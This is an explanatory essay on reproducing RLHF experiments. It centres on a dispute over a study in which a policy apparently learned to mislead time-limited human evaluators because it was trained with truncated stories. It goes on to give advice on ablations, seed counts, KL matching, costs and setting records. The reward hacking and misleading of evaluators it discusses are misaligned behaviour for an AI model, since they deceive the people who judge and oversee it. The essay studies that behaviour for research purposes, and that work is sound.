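In a reply included in the LessWrong post, Wen and colleagues defend the realism of their setup, arguing that popular RLHF libraries often truncate text and that many companies can't afford to train on long contexts, even if the largest laboratories can. They say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

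The argument about the reward model has some merit. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators had only three minutes. But they could at least search the passage for a suspicious quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that the earlier debate experiments, which the setup was meant to follow, gave judges other help, including a tool that verified quotations.

The argument is much weaker for the policy. Supervisors often lack time to read a document, but that is no reason to hide it from the model that answers questions about it. Truncation may be common in training code, but a team that noticed it was removing the answer from most prompts would normally fix it.

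Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers build with a known flaw to study it. They say they intended the flaws in the reward models but did not prompt, fine-tune or reward the policy to deceive people. That distinction is reasonable, since a flawed reward isn't an instruction to deceive. However, the paper presented its pipeline as standard and contrasted it with experiments that induce bad behaviour through unusual engineering. Readers needed to know about the missing stories to judge that contrast.

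Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions either choice. This claim is slightly too strong for the reward model, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the omission was shorthand.

### Checking the original run and its text

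A team that doubts a finding should first run the released code unchanged. Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original curves before testing a corrected version, which makes their later results informative. If they had started with the corrected version, a failure to find reward hacking could have been due to their own mistake. Deciding in advance which measurement counts as a reproduction also helps, because a matching reward curve is weak evidence of how people will judge the answers.

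The next step needs no training. The team decodes the exact tokens that the policy and the reward model receive, after the code has applied its templates and length limits, and reads a few dozen examples. Several simple tests can extend this to the whole dataset:

- **Add a marker.** Chandna and colleagues put an end marker after each programming problem, applied the length limit and counted how often the marker survived.
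- **Ask whether the question is still answerable.** A strong model can judge the shortened text, but it should first prove itself on the full text. GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story 95 percent of the time on the training data and 92 percent on the validation data.
- **Swap the story.** If the reward model gives an argument the same score when an unrelated story replaces the right one, it either can't see the story or is ignoring it.
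- **Compare with trivial policies.** If half of the correct answers are A, a policy that always answers A gets 50 percent. A trained policy near that figure may not be reading the question at all.

Some truncation is harmless in summarization, because the policy can still summarize whatever remains. In a 2024 experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the last paragraph of any post that exceeded the 512-token limit, which avoids ending mid-sentence. This shortened one prompt from 519 tokens to 449. In question answering, any cut can remove the answer, so it is safer to drop passages that don't fit and report how many were dropped.

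The same tests should cover the starting checkpoint, because a problem that existed before reinforcement learning can be mistaken for a result of it. KL divergence may not reveal the problem. If a policy starts by answering B 88.5 percent of the time, raising this to 98 percent takes only 0.06 nats. Even switching to A in 98 percent of answers takes about 2 nats, which is small for an RLHF run.

### Changing one setting at a time

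Once the text looks right, the team can change the suspected settings separately, usually by starting each new run from the original setup and correcting one setting. This can mislead when two settings affect the result only in combination.

Suppose a policy learns to mislead people only if it can't see the story and must also answer before reasoning. Correcting either setting in the original setup removes the effect, which makes that setting look like the sole cause. Both settings look harmless if a team instead starts from the corrected setup and breaks one at a time, because neither produces the effect alone. A team needs both kinds of test to discover that the settings interact. The control run above fits this explanation, but also several others.

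The re-run made three main changes, to the story, the model and the prompts. These give eight possible combinations of old and new settings, and Chandna and colleagues ran three. The most useful missing one is the old model and prompts with full stories. The average passage is too long for Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, but a team could use only the shorter passages, or give the policy only the paragraphs that contain the answer. Using the same questions in all eight combinations would keep the comparison fair.

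The same applies to optimization settings. If a new model requires a different learning rate, the team should also run the old model at a few learning rates to see whether the finding depends on the original value.

### Repeating runs over seeds

A team that does only one run per setting can't separate the setting's effect from chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated runs with new seeds as a control condition, because they show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In its fine-tuning experiments, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

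Some results are failures that either happen or don't, like the two collapses among Huang and colleagues' four 1B runs. The observed failure rate is 50 percent, but four runs say little about the true rate $p$. The lower end of an exact 95 percent interval is the value at which two or more failures would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

$$6p^2(1-p)^2+4p^3(1-p)+p^4=0.025$$

The solution is about 7 percent, and by symmetry the upper end is 93 percent. The same calculation gives these intervals for other numbers of runs:

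| Runs | 95% interval if none fail | 95% interval if half fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0–60% | 7–93% |
| 10 | 0–31% | 19–81% |
| 20 | 0–17% | 27–73% |

Even four successful runs out of four are compatible with a recipe that fails more than half the time.

For an average score, the number of seeds depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the difference to be detected, δ. The standard formula for two groups of runs, with a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is

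$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

seeds per setting. *What Broke & Why* measured a σ of about 5 points and gives 16 seeds for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain, which agrees with this formula. It warns against using the variation between prompts, or the wobble of a training curve, in place of σ.

Other projects found much less variation. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical RLOO runs of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent, and the runs' scores differed by about 1.6 points on familiar tasks and 2.0 on unfamiliar ones. *WinDOM* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to locate items on a screen, and scores from three seeds differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Both projects used tasks with checkable answers, so results may vary more when models are trained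 on preferences.

The starting checkpoint may also affect how much results vary between seeds. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO from two different supervised checkpoints, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.19 points for one checkpoint and 1.08 for the other. Three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation, however. The 95 percent interval extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it, so the two intervals overlap.

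Safety scores can vary more than accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. All five versions were more harmful than the original model, so the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. This was supervised fine-tuning, and a similar test of refusal or misleading answers under RLHF would be more directly relevant.

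A report also needs to state what each seed changes. *WinDOM*, for example, clearly states that its seed selects 8,000 prompts from the training data, shuffles them and controls the sampling of answers. The starting checkpoint stays the same across seeds, so the results exclude any variation from the supervised stage.

In RLHF, the reward model adds another source of variation. Suppose the reward model seed contributes a standard deviation of 4 points and the policy seed contributes 3. Averaging four policies trained against one reward model leaves a standard error of $\sqrt{4^2+3^2/4}$, or 4.3 points. Training a separate reward model for each policy reduces it to $\sqrt{(4^2+3^2)/4}$, or 2.5. A claim about RLHF in general needs the second design, because extra policy seeds can't average out the effect of using a single reward model.

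### Matching KL divergence and length

As with DPO and PPO, the team should compare the policies at equal KL divergence, using the same estimator. If the policy with cut stories ended at 30 nats and the one with full stories at 10, comparing their final checkpoints would mix the effect of cutting the stories with the effect of stronger optimization.

Someone choosing a recipe needs to compare settings at both equal KL divergence and equal training length, because the results can differ. A setting that makes the policy drift faster may look harmless at 10 nats of KL divergence but cause serious problems after 1,000 updates. When the starting models differ, as Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 do, the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same change in behaviour, so the team should plot the outcome against KL divergence for each model and compare the trends.

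Long arguments may also be more persuasive than short ones, so evaluators should see arguments of similar length, or the analysis should adjust for length.

### The cost of a small sweep

Each of the long-context runs by Chandna and colleagues used eight A100 chips for about three days, or 576 chip-hours. They could do only one run at a time and often waited days for the hardware. The table assumes $2 per chip-hour, though prices vary between providers.

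| Design | Runs | Chip-hours | Days on one eight-chip machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting at two values, four seeds each | 8 | 4,608 | 24 | $9,200 |
| Two settings in all four combinations, four seeds each | 16 | 9,216 | 48 | $18,400 |
| One setting at two values, 16 seeds each | 32 | 18,432 | 96 | $36,900 |
| One setting at two values, 99 seeds each | 198 | 114,048 | 594 | $228,100 |

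Many research groups could afford the first two designs, which could detect effects as large as those in the original paper if σ is around 5 points. The last design is unrealistic for an academic team, so small differences in safety scores will usually remain uncertain. Runs with shortened stories should cost less than these estimates because shorter prompts need less memory and time.

Human evaluation would cost about as much as the estimated cost of a single training run, plus the expense of recruiting and training the evaluators. In the original study's setup, judging 250 answers from each of two models at three minutes per answer would take 25 hours. The study paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so at an error rate of about 50 percent the payments would total roughly $1,100.

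A team with little money should therefore spend it in stages. Reading the inputs and testing the starting checkpoint cost almost nothing. One run of each combination of settings can then show which settings might matter, and the team can run more seeds for those. The final comparison should use new seeds, because the settings that looked most important in the first round did so partly by chance.

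### A record for every setting

The original authors' released code made the re-run possible, but other researchers had to read it line by line to find the 482-token limit. A published record with one line per setting would have made the limit visible. Each line needs the value, how the team chose it, the range it tried, the version of the code and any failed runs. The entries below are invented to show the format:

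| Setting | Value | How chosen | Range tried | Code version | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt limit | 8,192 tokens; longer prompts dropped (4%) | Longest that fit in memory | 4,096 and 8,192 | Data script 1.3 | None |
| Reward model input | Story, question, answers and argument | Same as human evaluators | Not varied | Reward code 2.0 | None |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05; $k_1$ in the reward | Highest score from a held-out judge | 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 | Trainer 1.8 | One collapse at 0.02 |
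| Score for unfinished answers | −4 | Below 99% of the reference policy's scores | −1 and −4 | Trainer 1.8 | One run at −1 stopped finishing its answers |
| PPO clipping range | 0.2 | Library default | Not varied | Trainer 1.8 | None |
| Seeds | Four, each with its own reward model | Fixed in advance | Not applicable | All of the above | Seed 3 collapsed; included in the averages |

The "How chosen" entry should separate values the team tuned from those it copied or left at a library's default, and name the measurement used to make the choice. If a team picked β by human approval, for example, its final approval rate will be somewhat inflated.

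A full record needs lines for at least these settings:

| Part of training | Settings to list |
|---|---|
| Text | Exact inputs of each model, prompt limit, share of prompts cut or dropped, padding token |
| Reward model | Starting weights, epochs, checkpoint rule, average score and spread within a prompt |
| KL penalty | β, estimator, placement, reference policy |
| Policy updates | Algorithm, batch and minibatch size, passes per batch, clipping range, λ, whitening, averaging of the loss |
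| Optimizer | Learning rate, warmup, schedule, epsilon |
| Sampling | Temperature, number of answers per prompt, length limit, score for unfinished answers, inference engine and number format |
| Stopping | Maximum length of training, stopping rule, number of checkpoints compared, final KL divergence |
| Seeds | Number of runs, and the stages and random choices that each seed controls |

The record should include a few decoded prompts, exactly as the policy and the reward model received them. Someone reading a prompt can easily see that a story was cut off before the relevant scene, but may not suspect it from a table entry such as "482 tokens".

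When counting failed runs, the team should include every run it started with the final recipe and give a reason for any it excludes. It can safely leave out a run that stopped because a chip broke, but leaving out a run that ended because the policy began producing nonsense would make the recipe look more reliable than it is.
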